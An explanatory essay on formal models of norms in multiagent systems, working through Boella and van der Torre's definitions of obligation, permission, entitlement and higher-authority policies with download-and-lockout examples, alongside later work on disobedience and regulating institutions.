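Beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose a1 thinks that a2 cannot observe its files or its deletions. If a1 also thinks that a2 believes the files are within the limit, it expects a2 to keep believing this and do nothing, so it keeps the oversized file. If a1 thinks that a2 believes they are over the limit, it expects a lockout whether or not it deletes the file, so it still keeps it. The threat of a lockout deters a1 only if a1 expects a2 to respond differently to compliance and violation. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*,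 point out that their approach covers many ways of breaking a norm in the belief that no sanction will follow.

The 2026 paper on disobedience adds further reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues use the word for any intentional violation of a norm. They distinguish four kinds by what the agent hopes for, and argue that an institution should respond to each differently:

| Kind | The agent | The institution |
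|---|---|---|
| direct violation | hopes nobody will notice, or finds the gain worth the sanction | sanctions it and checks its own monitoring |
| justified exception | offers a justification and expects no sanction | records the breach and waives or reduces the sanction |
| civil disobedience | acts openly to get the norm changed and accepts the sanction | sanctions it and records the protest for a review of the norm |
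| trolling | wants an audience and a sanction, and offers no reasons | sanctions it and ignores it when reviewing the norm |

The a1 with reversed priorities is a direct violator that finds the gain worth the sanction. The troll doesn't meet the six-clause definition because it has no desire to avoid the sanction. A justified exception corresponds to the row of the earlier table in which a1 keeps the file and a2 counts a violation without locking a1 out. Not locking a1 out after counting a violation is never a2's best reply in Example 5, because it leaves the punishment goal unfulfilled. To represent a waiver, the modeller must give a2 a further goal, such as not locking anybody out in an emergency, and rank it above punishment.

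Slavkovik and colleagues also have the agent consider more than a sanction and the burden of complying. In their main example, a social media platform bans images of female nipples. A user who wants to promote breast self-examination and make breastfeeding more accepted can obey, post discreetly or post in open protest. The user compares the options two at a time. Each reason for one option over another gets two weights, one for how strongly it supports the first option and one for how strongly it counts against the second. An option is acceptable if the total support for it at least equals the total weight against it. It is required if the total weight against the alternative exceeds the total support for it.

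When the user compares open protest with obeying, the support for protest is 8 and the weight against it is 3, so protest is acceptable. The weight against obeying is 5 and the support for it is 4, so protest is required. Protest also wins against discreet posting. These weights are illustrative, and the verdict depends on them. If avoiding a ban gave obeying 3 points of support instead of 2, the support for obeying would equal the weight against it, and the user could reasonably either protest or obey. Because the weights add up, several modest reasons can together outweigh the fear of a sanction, which is not possible under the method Dastani and van der Torre used to derive an ordering from a ranking of single rules.

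In their 2026 account, Slavkovik and colleagues deliberately leave out the goals and beliefs of individual agents so that the account can apply to AI agents whose internal design nobody knows. The modeller therefore has to supply the weight of the sanction, with one number for the risk of detection and another for how bad a ban would be for the agent, whereas in Example 5 a1 works out from a2's rules whether a lockout will follow.

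They also assume that the institution classifies violations correctly, and leave agents' challenges to its decisions for future work. They set whistleblowing aside as a special problem of privacy. They ran no experiments, arguing that they would have learned no more from a toy implementation than from conceptual analysis. Their account covers a single normative system, so it could describe a1's choice about the file but not the position of a2, which enforces its own rules on a1 while a3 enforces other rules on a2.

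## Writing the permission and testing each of its conditions

A ban on downloads deters every user who fears the sanction, including users the provider does not want to punish. A permission lets the provider, a2, exempt these users and keep the ban for everyone else. The legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio, whom Hansen and van der Torre quote, held that permissive norms serve to abolish an imperative "in certain circumstances or with reference to certain persons". In the running example, a2 forbids all downloads and threatens a lockout, but permits registered members to download.

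### The definition

The ban already gives a2 a set of rules, and Definition 11 of the 2003 paper adds one more. The user, a1, believes that it is permitted to do x in context q, written P1,2(x | q), if the following rule is in both D2 and G2, the desires and goals that a1 attributes to a2:

q ∧ x → ¬V1,2(x)

If q is "a1 is a registered member" and x is "a1 downloads the file", the rule gives a2 the goal of not counting a registered member's download as a violation. Swapping x and ¬x turns the permission into an exemption from an obligation. For example, a2 could allow users on a paid plan to leave oversized files on the server.

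The definition involves belief twice, although the rule contains no symbol for it. In full, the rule says that a1 believes a2 has this goal: if a2 believes that a1 is registered and has downloaded the file, a2 does not count the download as a violation.

In standard deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden", so every act is either permitted or forbidden, and never both. Here, the ban and the permission are separate rules, so a2 can have either, both or neither. A provider with a general ban and an exception for members has both. Obligation does not imply permission either. An obligation to download contains rules about V1,2(¬x), the violation of not downloading, but none about V1,2(x), the violation of downloading. A provider that obliges a1 to download therefore need not have the goal of not counting the download as a violation, although it has no reason to object to the download.

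The definition also depends on the exact form of the rule. If a2 has the rule for registered members, it does not automatically have a separate rule for registered members who download at night, even though it would treat them the same way. A permission for "members or invited guests" takes two rules, because the condition of a rule is a list of literals that must all hold.

Other formal systems also treat permissions as exceptions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses several types of explicit permission that work as exceptions to opposite obligations. In Boella and van der Torre's version, the exception takes effect through a2's choice of reply.

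### A ban with an exception for members

Boella and van der Torre's definitions are enough to work through a local permission on its own, though they do not do so themselves. Let s be "a2 locks a1 out". The provider, a2, has the unconditional ban O1,2(¬x, s | ⊤) and the permission P1,2(x | q). The ban gives a2 three goals: that a1 does not download (compliance), that a2 counts a download as a violation (recognition) and that a violation leads to a lockout (punishment). The provider would also rather not accuse anybody or lock anybody out. The user, a1, wants the file but minds a lockout more, so the ban alone would stop a1 from downloading.

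If a1 downloads the file and a2 believes that a1 is registered, a2's four possible replies leave these rules unfulfilled:

| a2's reply | a2's unfulfilled goals | a2's other unfulfilled desires | a1's unfulfilled desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | compliance; recognition | none | none |
| counts a violation and locks a1 out | compliance; permission | no accusations; no sanctions | avoid a lockout |
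| counts a violation only | compliance; permission; punishment | no accusations | none |
| locks a1 out only | compliance; recognition | no sanctions | avoid a lockout |

As with the oversized file, a2 acts too late to affect compliance. It could count a violation or lock a1 out, but it has no reason to do only one of the two. The provider's two serious options are therefore to do nothing and give up recognition, or to do both and give up the permission. Its choice depends on how it ranks these two goals.

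If a2 believes that a1 is not registered, the condition of the permission is false, so the rule cannot be unfulfilled. In that case, the best a2 can do after a download is to count a violation and lock a1 out, which leaves only compliance unfulfilled. The next table gives a2's optimal reply in each case, assuming that a2 compares sets of goals by first removing the goals they share.

| Rank of the permission against recognition | Reply if a2 believes a1 is registered | Reply if a2 believes a1 is not registered |
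|---|---|---|
| above | does nothing | counts a violation and locks a1 out |
| below | counts a violation and locks a1 out | counts a violation and locks a1 out |
| not comparable | either of these two replies | counts a violation and locks a1 out |
| equal | does nothing | counts a violation and locks a1 out |

The last two rows differ because a selfish stable agent considers its desires only when its unfulfilled goals rank equally. If the permission and recognition rank equally, a2 compares its desires. Both rules are desires as well as goals, so they balance again, and a2 decides in a1's favour because it is reluctant to accuse and sanction. If the two goals are not comparable, a2 does not consider its desires, and both replies are optimal. Forgetting to rank two goals therefore has a different effect from ranking them equally.

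If a1 is registered and expects a2 to recognise its membership, a1 downloads the file when the permission ranks at least as high as recognition and refrains when the permission ranks lower. If the two goals are not comparable, a1 downloads under the 2003 definition of an optimal decision, but under the more cautious definition in the contracts paper neither choice is better.

### The context

If the modeller leaves q out, the rule becomes x → ¬V1,2(x). If this rule ranks above recognition, a2 never counts a download as a violation. The ban remains among a2's goals, but it no longer deters any selfish user. If the rule ranks below recognition, it exempts nobody. So a2 needs the context q to serve its members and still deter outsiders.

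This mistake is easy to make. In the last worked example of the 2003 paper, a2 forbids an act but permits it in one context, and the permission ranks above the prohibition. But the rule printed for the permission omits that context. Taken literally, it would exempt everybody from the prohibition.

A context also has to hold at the right moment. Definition 11 builds q from a1's decisions and the state of the world at moments 1 and 2, after a1 has acted. Suppose a2 permits downloads to users who have credit, and each download uses one credit. A user with one credit left downloads a file. By the time a2 judges the download, the user has no credit, so the permission does not apply and a2 locks the user out. The modeller can avoid this by using a fact that the download does not change, such as "a1 had credit when it asked for the file".

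The ban and the permission must also overlap. If a2 forbids only non-members from downloading, a permission for members has nothing to override, and deleting it would not change a2's reply to anyone. The permission could still matter later if a2 adds a ban that covers members.

### What the provider believes about the context

A provider whose membership list is out of date starts with the belief ¬q⁰ even if a1 is registered. If the provider cannot observe membership and has no belief rules about it, this belief carries over to moment 1, so the permission does not apply and a2 locks a1 out for downloading.

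If a1 knows about the old list, it predicts this reply and does not download. The permission exists and may rank above every other goal a2 has, but it is of no use to a1. The old list also removes the threat for users whose membership has lapsed, whom a2 meant to keep out, because a2 still believes that they are registered.

The modeller can correct this in three ways. The simplest is to add membership to the facts a2 can observe. Another is to let a1 show a membership certificate, c, and give a2 the belief rule c → q¹. On seeing the certificate, a2 concludes that a1 is registered, which replaces its old belief. A forged certificate would also convince a2 that an outsider is registered, unless a2 can observe membership directly, in which case the observation takes precedence over the rule. The third way is to make the certificate itself the context and write P1,2(x | c), so that a2 needs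 no belief about membership. An outsider who uses a member's certificate is then permitted to download, whereas under the belief rule a2 would have mistaken the outsider for somebody it permits.

In the 2003 model, a2 replies once and cannot correct a mistake. In the system that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, the institution can amend missing or inconsistent information about a case before classifying the agent's behaviour. If the amendment changes the context, the institution reassesses which norms applied and whether the agent broke any of them, and it stores the reason for the change. If a member's registration was discovered at this stage, the institution could record compliance instead of a violation.

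### A goal, and one about violations

The permission has to be one of a2's goals. If it were only a desire, a2 would compare its goals first. Doing nothing would leave compliance and recognition unfulfilled, while a lockout with a recognised violation would leave only compliance unfulfilled. It would therefore lock the member out, however highly it ranked the desire not to treat members as violators.

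Definition 11 requires the permission to be a desire as well as a goal, which matters only when the goals rank equally. In their worked examples, Boella and van der Torre rank recognition above the reluctance to accuse and sanction. If the permission were only a goal and tied with recognition, a2 would turn to its desires, where recognition would outrank that reluctance, and a2 would lock the member out. If the permission is also a desire, a2 does nothing.

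The goal must also belong to the agent that decides about violations. If another user tells a1 that it may download the file, a2's goals and reply do not change. In *Permission vs authorization*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) trace this requirement to control over the resource, because permissions are exceptions to obligations, obligations rest on sanctions, and sanctions require that control.

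The goal in Definition 11 is about the violation, not the sanction. If a2 instead had the goal of not locking out members who download (q ∧ x → ¬s), and ranked punishment below both this goal and recognition, it would give members only a waiver. They would keep their access but have a violation on record, which matters to a user that minds being considered a violator or expects a2 to be stricter next time.

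Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish these two outcomes by separating the norms from the enforcement policy. Their system gives each case one of three statuses: compliant, breached, or breached with the sanction waived. To get a waiver, the agent must offer a justification. The institution checks that the justification is relevant, agrees with the account of what happened and does not conflict with reliable evidence. The enforcement policy must also allow a waiver in such a case.

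### Which goal ranks higher

Definition 11 does not include the ranking. Boella and van der Torre add separately that the permission overrides the obligation if its goal ranks above the goal of counting the act as a violation. (Their sentence refers to counting ¬x, although the permission is to do x.) A permission that ranks too low therefore still meets the definition. A member can correctly believe that it is permitted to download, and a2 can still lock it out for downloading, so such a permission gives the member no reason to behave differently from an outsider.

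The ranking becomes more delicate when a2 has several bans on the same act. Suppose a2 forbids downloads in general and has a separate, stricter ban on downloads while the server is overloaded. A violation variable does not record which ban a1 broke, so the permission for members competes with both bans at once:

| Where the permission ranks | Member downloads on a quiet day | Member downloads during an overload |
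|---|---|---|
| above both bans | no violation | no violation |
| between the two | no violation | violation and lockout |
| below both bans | violation and lockout | violation and lockout |

A provider that wants members to stay away during an overload can rank the permission between the two bans. If it ranks the permission above both, it unintentionally lifts the stricter ban for members. Alternatively, the provider can write the exception into the permission's context by permitting members to download while the server is not overloaded. The permission can then safely rank above both bans.

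A permission protects members from a later ban only if it outranks that ban too. If a2 adds a ban on downloads without ranking it against the permission, members no longer know which reply to expect.

Twenty years later, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) were still asking how to define obligations that permissive norms can override, and left prioritized norms for further research.

### What the user believes about the provider

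Definition 11 covers only what a1 believes about a2. To describe a mistaken belief, the modeller also has to write down a2's actual goals and compare them with a1's belief. Boella and van der Torre's informal definition provides the standard for this comparison, since it refers to the goals a2 has and not to a1's belief about them.

Take a registered member that wants the file but minds a lockout more, and a provider that knows it is registered. If the permission exists, let it rank above recognition:

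| | a1 believes in the permission | a1 does not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| a2 has the goal | a1 downloads the file; a2 does nothing | a1 goes without the file for no reason |
| a2 lacks the goal | a1 downloads the file; a2 counts a violation and locks it out | a1 goes without the file and avoids a lockout |

If a1 has not heard of a permission, it stays as cautious as it would be under the ban, and if it wrongly believes it has permission, it is no longer deterred. In the bottom left case, a2 still has every goal it needs to enforce its ban and does enforce it, but it has failed to prevent the download.

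Making membership observable corrects a2's mistakes about a1, but a1 can still be wrong about its own membership, even when it is right about a2's goals. Suppose a1's registration failed, but a1 thinks it succeeded. It knows that a2 permits members to download and can look up who is a member. Because the 2003 model derives a2's expected observations from a1's own view of the world, a1 predicts that a2 will find it registered. Instead, a2 finds no registration and locks a1 out.

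Experience also can't reliably show a1 whether it has permission. If a1 downloads the file and isn't punished, a2 may have a permission that ranks above the ban, but a2 may also have no ban or may not have noticed the download. A user that sees others download without punishment faces the same uncertainty, and also doesn't know whether those users were members.

In the 2003 definitions, good faith does not affect a2's reply, because its rules depend on whether a1 is registered and has downloaded the file, not on what a1 believed. Slavkovik and colleagues allow for good faith by separating unintentional violations from disobedience. They list five kinds of excuse from earlier work, and four of them fit mistakes about permission:

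- A user who thought that a2 had a permission it lacks has an epistemic excuse, which concerns what the agent knew.
- A user who knew about both the ban and the permission but thought that the permission ranked higher has a norm-based excuse.
- A user who took a trial account to be a registration has a counts-as excuse, which concerns how to interpret what applies.
- A user who downloaded the file because everybody else did has a social excuse.

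The fifth kind concerns agents that lacked the power to comply. If the institution accepts an excuse, it keeps the breach on record but usually responds more mildly, and it may try to clarify its rules. If it rejects the excuse, it treats the user as an ordinary violator.

### Being permitted without being welcome

A provider can permit a download without wanting it, because the compliance rule ⊤ → ¬x belongs to the ban and the permission does not remove that rule. The compliance goal therefore stays unfulfilled in the first table even when a2 does nothing. In Example 6 of the 2003 paper, pressure from a higher authority leads a2 to let a download pass, and Boella and van der Torre likewise list the goal that a1 not download among those a2 leaves unfulfilled.

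This makes no difference to a selfish user, which cares only about a2's reply. A respectful agent, which tries to fulfil the authority's goals, would not download even though it is permitted to. Boella and van der Torre do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. Oddly, it means that a permission of this kind is useful only to users that care less about what a2 wants.

The modeller can avoid this by narrowing the ban instead. If a2 forbids downloads only to non-members, O1,2(¬x, s | ¬q), it has no goal about what members download, and a respectful member can download the file. Selfish users behave the same under either version if a2 has no other bans on downloads and the permission in the first version ranks above the ban. But the narrower ban leaves members with only a weak permission. If a2 later forbids downloads during an overload, members have no rule that exempts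 them, whereas an explicit permission that ranks high enough would still protect them. The modeller can give members both advantages by narrowing the ban and adding the permission, although the permission will have nothing to override at first.

None of this means that a2 wants members to download. To want that, a2 would need a further goal, q → x, which would conflict with the compliance goal of a general ban.

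### Access and interference

The permission does not make the download possible either. It governs how a2 treats a download but does not change the belief rules that determine whether the download gives a1 a working copy. Boella and van der Torre note that a user cannot access a web server's files if the server does not answer the request. A provider that permits downloads but ignores every request has not acted against any goal in Definition 11. To get the file, and not only avoid blame for trying, a user needs a provider that also has a reason to respond.

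The permission also does not stop others from interfering, because it concerns only whether a2 counts a1's download as a violation. If another user floods the server with requests until a1's download fails, a1's permission is unchanged. To prevent such interference, a2 would have to forbid it separately for the other users.

The provider, a2, can itself interfere without withdrawing the permission. Let r be "a1 is dangerous", and suppose a2 also has the goal r → s, to lock out dangerous users. If a2 believes that a registered a1 is dangerous, doing nothing after a download leaves this goal unfulfilled, along with compliance and recognition. Locking a1 out without counting a violation leaves only the last two unfulfilled. If the permission ranks above recognition, this lockout is now a2's best reply, so a1 loses its access even though a2 has kept the permission.

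The new goal does not depend on whether a1 downloads anything, so a1 would have lost its access in any case. Since a1 expects this, a lockout meant to protect the server gives a1 no reason to avoid downloading the file first.

### Checking a written permission

These results suggest that a modeller checking a permission such as "registered members may download" should first work through a2's actual rules and beliefs, then compare them with what users believe.

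| Step | What to check | Symptom of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some ban, present or expected, covers the act in this context. | Deleting the permission changes nothing. |
| 2 | The rule includes the context, and the act does not make the context false. | Outsiders download freely, or a user's last credit earns it a lockout. |
| 3 | The rule is one of a2's goals. | The provider regrets every lockout and carries it out anyway. |
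| 4 | The rule is about the violation, not the sanction. | Members keep their access but collect violations. |
| 5 | The rule ranks above each ban that it should override, and below any that should still apply to members. | Members fare no better than outsiders, or they download during an overload. |
| 6 | The provider can tell when the context holds. | New members get locked out while former members get through. |
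| 7 | The provider has no other goal that calls for the sanction. | Members lose access with no violation on record. |
| 8 | Users know about the rule, and know whether the context holds for them. | Members hold back needlessly, or users download in good faith and get locked out. |
| 9 | No remaining goal of a2 opposes the act, if respectful users are supposed to make use of the permission. | Only selfish members download. |

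## Letting a higher authority require or overrule a permission

So far, a2 has dealt with a1 without oversight. But a2 belongs to a community whose authority, a3, can make it tolerate downloads it forbids or punish downloads it permits. Boella and van der Torre call a2's rules local policies and a3's rules global policies. Some global policies apply directly to users, such as a ban on passing on passwords. Others apply to local policies. For example, a3 may oblige providers to permit access, oblige them to forbid it, or let them choose.

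### What a rule about permissions can require

If a3 obliged every provider to issue a permission to members, a provider a2 could post a notice that members may download, lock out the first member that did, and claim to have obeyed. Obliging a2 to have the goal that Definition 11 describes would not help, because nobody can inspect a2's goals, but a3 can see how a2 treats a member that downloads.

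Boella and van der Torre therefore define global policies by what a2 does about violations. This takes no new kind of norm. V1,2(x) is one of a2's decisions, so a3 can oblige, forbid or permit a2 to make it, just as a2 can oblige, forbid or permit a1 to download. In the three definitions below, the last two are adapted to a permission to do x, since the paper prints them for a permission not to do x:

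Obligation to oblige (Definition 12): O2,3(O1,2(x | q)) = O2,3(V1,2(¬x) | q ∧ ¬x)

Obligation to permit (Definition 13): O2,3(P1,2(x | q)) = O2,3(¬V1,2(x) | q ∧ x)

Permission to permit (Definition 14): P2,3(P1,2(x | q)) = P2,3(¬V1,2(x) | q ∧ x)

Under the first, a2 must count a1's failure to do x in context q as a violation. Under the second, a2 must not count x as a violation if a1 does it in that context. (The paper's prose once has ¬x here, where it must mean x.) Under the third, a2 is free not to count x as a violation. A permission to forbid has no numbered definition, but the same method gives P2,3(V1,2(x) | q ∧ x), which leaves a2 free to treat x as a violation.

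The right-hand sides are ordinary obligations and permissions, so the earlier definitions apply to them one level up. If x is "a1 downloads the file" and q is "a1 is a registered member", an obligation to permit gives a3 these attitudes:

| Name | Whose attitude | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| compliance | a3's desire and goal | q ∧ x → ¬V1,2(x) |
| recognition | a3's desire and goal | q ∧ x ∧ V1,2(x) → V2,3(V1,2(x)) |
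| no accusations | a3's desire | ⊤ → ¬V2,3(V1,2(x)) |

The nested variable V2,3(V1,2(x)) means that a3 counts it as a violation by a2 that a2 counted the download as a violation by a1.

A permission to permit gives a3 only one rule, q ∧ x ∧ ¬V1,2(x) → ¬V2,3(¬V1,2(x)), which is the goal of not counting a2's leniency as a violation. Like any permission, it matters only where a ban would otherwise apply. For example, a3 might oblige providers to punish every download of copyrighted files but permit a provider with a licence to let members download them.

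The method can continue upwards. Suppose the community belongs to a federation with its own authority, a4, which wants communities to protect their members' access:

O3,4(O2,3(P1,2(x | q)))

= O3,4(O2,3(¬V1,2(x) | q ∧ x))

= O3,4(V2,3(V1,2(x)) | q ∧ x ∧ V1,2(x))

The first step applies Definition 13, and the second applies Definition 12 one level up. So if a member downloads and a2 counts this as a violation, a3 must count a2's accusation as a violation. Boella and van der Torre reduce an obligation to oblige an authority to oblige a1 in the same way, although their last line is missing a negation sign inside the outer violation variable.

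### Entitlement

When a3 obliges a2 to permit a1's access, Boella and van der Torre say that a1 is *entitled* to it, regardless of a2's local policy. They take the term from Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Marek Sergot, who proposed it for systems with no central administrator to ensure that every component carries out the access rules. For Sadighi Firozabadi and Sergot, an entitled user has permission, and the controller of the resource is also obliged to grant access on request. They stress that this obligation does not guarantee access, because the controller can violate it.

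The two versions differ in what they demand of a2. A server that never answers members' requests still meets the obligation in Definition 13, because it accuses nobody. To express the original notion, a modeller can add a second obligation from a3, O2,3(g | q ∧ y), where y is "a1 requests the file" and g is "a2 sends the file". This fits the order of moves, since a2 decides after a1 makes its request.

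### A ban that a2 does not dare to enforce

Example 6 of the 2003 paper illustrates entitlement. The provider, a2, locally forbids all downloads and threatens a lockout, s. The authority, a3, obliges a2 to permit downloads by members, and a1 is a member. a1 wants a copy of the file more than it wants to avoid the lockout.

The provider has the three goals of its ban (compliance, recognition and punishment) and one goal that concerns a3, ⊤ → ¬V2,3(V1,2(x)). This is the goal that a3 does not count a2's accusation as a violation, called "good standing" below. It ranks above recognition, and recognition ranks above a2's reluctance to accuse and sanction. Once a1 has downloaded the file, a2 has four possible replies:

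| a2's reply | a3's response | a2's unfulfilled goals | a2's other unfulfilled desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | does nothing | compliance; recognition | none |
| counts a violation and locks a1 out | counts a violation by a2 | compliance; good standing | no accusations; no sanctions |
| counts a violation only | counts a violation by a2 | compliance; punishment; good standing | no accusations |
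| locks a1 out only | does nothing | compliance; recognition | no sanctions |

Compliance is lost in every row. Of the two serious options, doing nothing costs a2 recognition, and enforcing the ban costs it good standing, which it values more. It therefore does nothing, and a1 gets the file and keeps its access. (The printed comparison lists only good standing as the cost of enforcing the ban and leaves out compliance, which does not affect the result.)

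This a1 would have downloaded the file even without a3's policy, because it ranks the file above its access. The policy only affects whether it is locked out afterwards. A user that would rather keep its access than get the file would download the file only because of the policy, provided it knows about the policy and believes that a2 cares about its good standing.

Agent a2 never permits the download in the sense of Definition 11. It still has every goal in its ban and no goal of exempting members. Its conduct still satisfies the obligation to permit, because Definition 13 requires only that it not count a violation. An entitlement can therefore protect a1 without giving it a local permission. The protection then depends entirely on a3. If a2 stopped expecting a3 to react, it would lock out the next member that downloaded.

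The example also relies on a modelling choice that is easy to miss. It gives a3 no sanction, so not being counted as a violator is itself one of a2's goals. Under the full definition of obligation, a3 would threaten to suspend a2 from the community, but a2 would only have to *desire* to avoid the suspension. A desire cannot outweigh the goals of a2's ban, so a2 would lock a1 out and accept the suspension, however much it disliked it. The threat works only if avoiding suspension is one of a2's goals and ranks above recognition.

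### What a3 has to see

In Example 6, the recognition rule for a3 is given as V1,2(x) → V2,3(V1,2(x)). It omits the conditions that a1 is a member and has downloaded the file. Taken literally, the rule means that whenever a2 treats a download as a violation, a3 treats that as a violation by a2, even if a1 is not a member. A provider that wants to stay in good standing would then stop enforcing its ban against everyone, including non-members.

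Restoring the conditions causes a second problem. Under the 2003 definitions, a3's picture of the world begins after a1 has acted and includes only the facts resulting from a1's decisions, not the decisions themselves, so a3 cannot represent x. In the example, a3 also starts without the belief that a1 was a member when it downloaded the file.

The example solves both problems by letting a3 observe all of a2's decisions and the state of the world after them. At that point, a1 is still a member (q²) and has a copy of the file (p²), so the modeller can write the rule as q² ∧ p² ∧ V1,2(x) → V2,3(V1,2(x)). In a real community, this would mean keeping a record of members and downloads that a3 can read. a3 also has to be able to see the accusation, for example as an entry in a2's log. If a2 decided in private, a3 would see only the lockout and would have to guess the reason.

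### The suspected hacker

Boella and van der Torre extend the example to a user who may be dangerous. Let r¹ mean "a1 is dangerous" and o¹ "a1 has damaged a2's system". The provider believes that a download by a dangerous user causes damage (r¹ ∧ x → o¹), and its highest goal is to avoid damage (⊤ → ¬o¹). They claim that if a2 believes a1 is a hacker, it will punish a1 and accept that a3 will consider it a violator.

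The claim does not follow from the printed rules. The damage, o¹, belongs to moment 1, after a1 decides and before a2 does. Once a dangerous a1 downloads the file, a2 believes that the damage has happened, and none of its four replies can undo it. The goal of avoiding damage, like compliance, is therefore unfulfilled in every row of the table. If a2 sets aside the goals its replies share and compares the rest, it faces the same choice as before and tolerates the hacker. The prospect of a lockout would not have stopped this a1 either, because it prefers getting the file to keeping its access.

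The claim needs a belief rule under which a2 can still prevent the damage. The damage must come after a2's decision (o²) and depend on it, and a2's highest goal must change to ⊤ → ¬o². The rule can make the damage depend on either of a2's two decisions, and the choice matters:

| a2's belief about the damage | a2's best reply to a dangerous a1 | a3's response |
|---|---|---|
| r¹ ∧ x → o¹ (as printed) | does nothing | does nothing |
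| r¹ ∧ x ∧ ¬V1,2(x) → o² | counts a violation and locks a1 out | counts a violation by a2 |
| r¹ ∧ x ∧ ¬s → o² | locks a1 out without counting a violation | does nothing |

The second rule produces the result the paper claims. If a2 were tolerant, it would now fail to achieve its highest goal, so it gives up its good standing instead. But the rule is an implausible description of a server, because it makes the accusation itself prevent the damage.

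In the third rule the lockout prevents the damage, which is more realistic. The provider can then protect its system and keep its good standing by locking a1 out without accusing it of anything. Definition 13 forbids only the accusation, so a2 can deny a1 access without defying a3, and a3 has no grounds to object even though a1 is entitled to that access.

To rule this out, a3 needs a second obligation, O2,3(¬s | q ∧ x), which forbids a2 to lock out members that download. If a2 also has the goal of not violating this obligation, but ranks it below avoiding damage, it will still lock out a dangerous a1, and a3 will count the lockout as a violation. This is close to the paper's conclusion, except that here a2's violation is the lockout rather than the accusation.

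### A permission that a2 does not dare to honour

In Example 7, the higher authority a3 overrules a permission instead of requiring one. The provider, a2, forbids downloads in general but permits members to download, and it ranks this permission above the recognition goal of its ban. Without a3, it would not count a member's download as a violation. But a3 obliges a2 to forbid all downloads, which by Definition 12 means that a2 must count every download as a violation. Good standing is now the goal that a3 does not count a2's leniency as a violation, ⊤ → ¬V2,3(¬V1,2(x)), and a2 ranks this goal above both the permission and recognition.

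Besides the permission's missing context, q¹, the printed rules contain a second slip: a3's recognition rule lacks a negation, so that as printed a3 would react when a2 does accuse a1. With both repaired, a member's download leaves a2 these options:

| a2's reply | a3's response | a2's unfulfilled goals |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | counts a violation by a2 | compliance; recognition; good standing |
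| counts a violation and locks a1 out | does nothing | compliance; permission |
| counts a violation only | does nothing | compliance; permission; punishment |
| locks a1 out only | counts a violation by a2 | compliance; recognition; good standing |

The provider counts a violation and locks a1 out. Its permission meets Definition 11 and outranks the local ban, and a1 really is a member, but the permission does not protect anyone. In this example, a1 downloads the file anyway and accepts the lockout. A user that minded the lockout more would need to know a3's policy as well as a2's, because the local notice alone would lead it to expect no trouble.

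Rex's permission in the hunting case cancelled the Minister's ban, but a3 cannot cancel a2's rules. The local permission remains one of a2's goals, and a3's policy only gives a2 a stronger reason to act against it. If a2 ranked the permission above its good standing, it would let the download pass and accept that a3 counts this as a violation. It would also let the download pass if it thought a3 was not watching.

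Definition 12 also lets a2 obey a3 in form only. Before the definitions, Boella and van der Torre say that an obligation to oblige requires a2 to recognise violations and sanction them, but the definition requires only recognition. In Example 7, the lockout comes from a2's own punishment goal. If a2 also had a higher-priority goal of waiving the lockout for members, a2 would satisfy Definition 12 without deterring any member that fears only the lockout.

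*Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis on institutions that regulate other institutions, connects this to von Wright's view that norms about norms serve to transmit will. On this view, an authority that requires others to impose an obligation wants people to fulfil the obligation, not just for it to exist. King concludes that the higher authority must enforce its rule against the lower one and must also require the lower one to enforce the resulting rule against everybody else. His example is the European Union's Data Retention Directive, which required member states to make communications companies store data about calls and to punish companies that failed to do so. In the running case, a3 can meet the second requirement by adding O2,3(s | x), an obligation to lock out anyone who downloads.

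### Bans that nobody tests

Boella and van der Torre tie a3's policies to a2's reaction, so a2 can violate such a policy only once there is something to react to. Suppose a1 fears a lockout more than it wants the file and does not know about a3's policy on members. It reads a2's ban, expects a lockout and does not download the file. The condition in Definition 13 is therefore never true, and a2 has not violated its obligation to permit members' downloads. A ban that deterred every member would never bring a2 into conflict with a3, although it would defeat the purpose of the entitlement more thoroughly than an occasional lockout.

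King notes the same feature in a later version of the theory, which *Security Policies for Sharing Knowledge in Virtual Communities* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) applies to providers that control access to documents. In his own framework, by contrast, a lower institution violates a higher rule merely by imposing an obligation or prohibition that the higher rule forbids, whether or not anyone ever disobeys the lower institution. The framework is meant to check a set of rules before they come into use, for example whether a national law implements a European directive in time.

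This check would catch a2's ban on the day a2 issued it. However, it only works on written rules, and it would pass a provider that published a permission but locked members out anyway. King also leaves the punishment of bad rules to a process outside his framework, so the two methods complement each other. A community could check published policies when providers submit them and watch for lockouts afterwards.

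Written rules at different levels are harder to compare than the rules in the file example, because higher rules tend to be more abstract. King describes how the European Court of Justice found that the Data Retention Directive conflicted with the right to fair processing of personal data in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court first had to decide that storing data about calls counts as storing personal data, and that doing so without consent counts as unfair processing. King's framework uses counts-as rules for these steps. This difficulty does not arise in the 2003 model, because a3's rules refer to exactly the same x as a2's. If a3 required providers to permit "reasonable use", somebody would have to decide whether downloading a large file at noon was reasonable.

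### Discretion, and who checks a3

The case for nested rules is that they let a2 run its own server within limits set by the community. In *Local vs Global Policies and Centralized vs Decentralized Control in Virtual Communities*, Boella and Van der Torre (2004) hold that providers should write their own policies, consistent with the global ones. In Example 6, a2 keeps the ban that conflicts with a3's policy among its goals but does not enforce it against members.

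Common rules also help the providers. Each can use the others' servers, so each might like to download from everybody without serving anyone. King cites research on a similar problem in the European Union, where common workplace safety standards stopped member states from competing for business by relaxing their rules. He also argues against simply overriding local rules, because higher levels should leave to lower ones whatever those can regulate themselves. The Data Retention Directive, for instance, let each state choose a storage period between six months and two years.

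a3 can give a2 this kind of discretion through its choice of context. If a2's obligation to permit members' downloads applies only while the server is not overloaded, a2 can decide for itself what to do at busy times. a3 can also grant discretion by permitting a2 to forbid something. To allow providers to keep out suspected hackers, a3 could add P2,3(V1,2(x) | r ∧ x), which gives a3 the goal r ∧ x ∧ V1,2(x) → ¬V2,3(V1,2(x)). If this goal ranks above a3's goal of counting such accusations as violations, a2 can punish a dangerous member without losing its good standing. But whether r holds depends on what a3 believes, so a provider with private grounds for suspicion still acts at its own risk unless it can convince a3.

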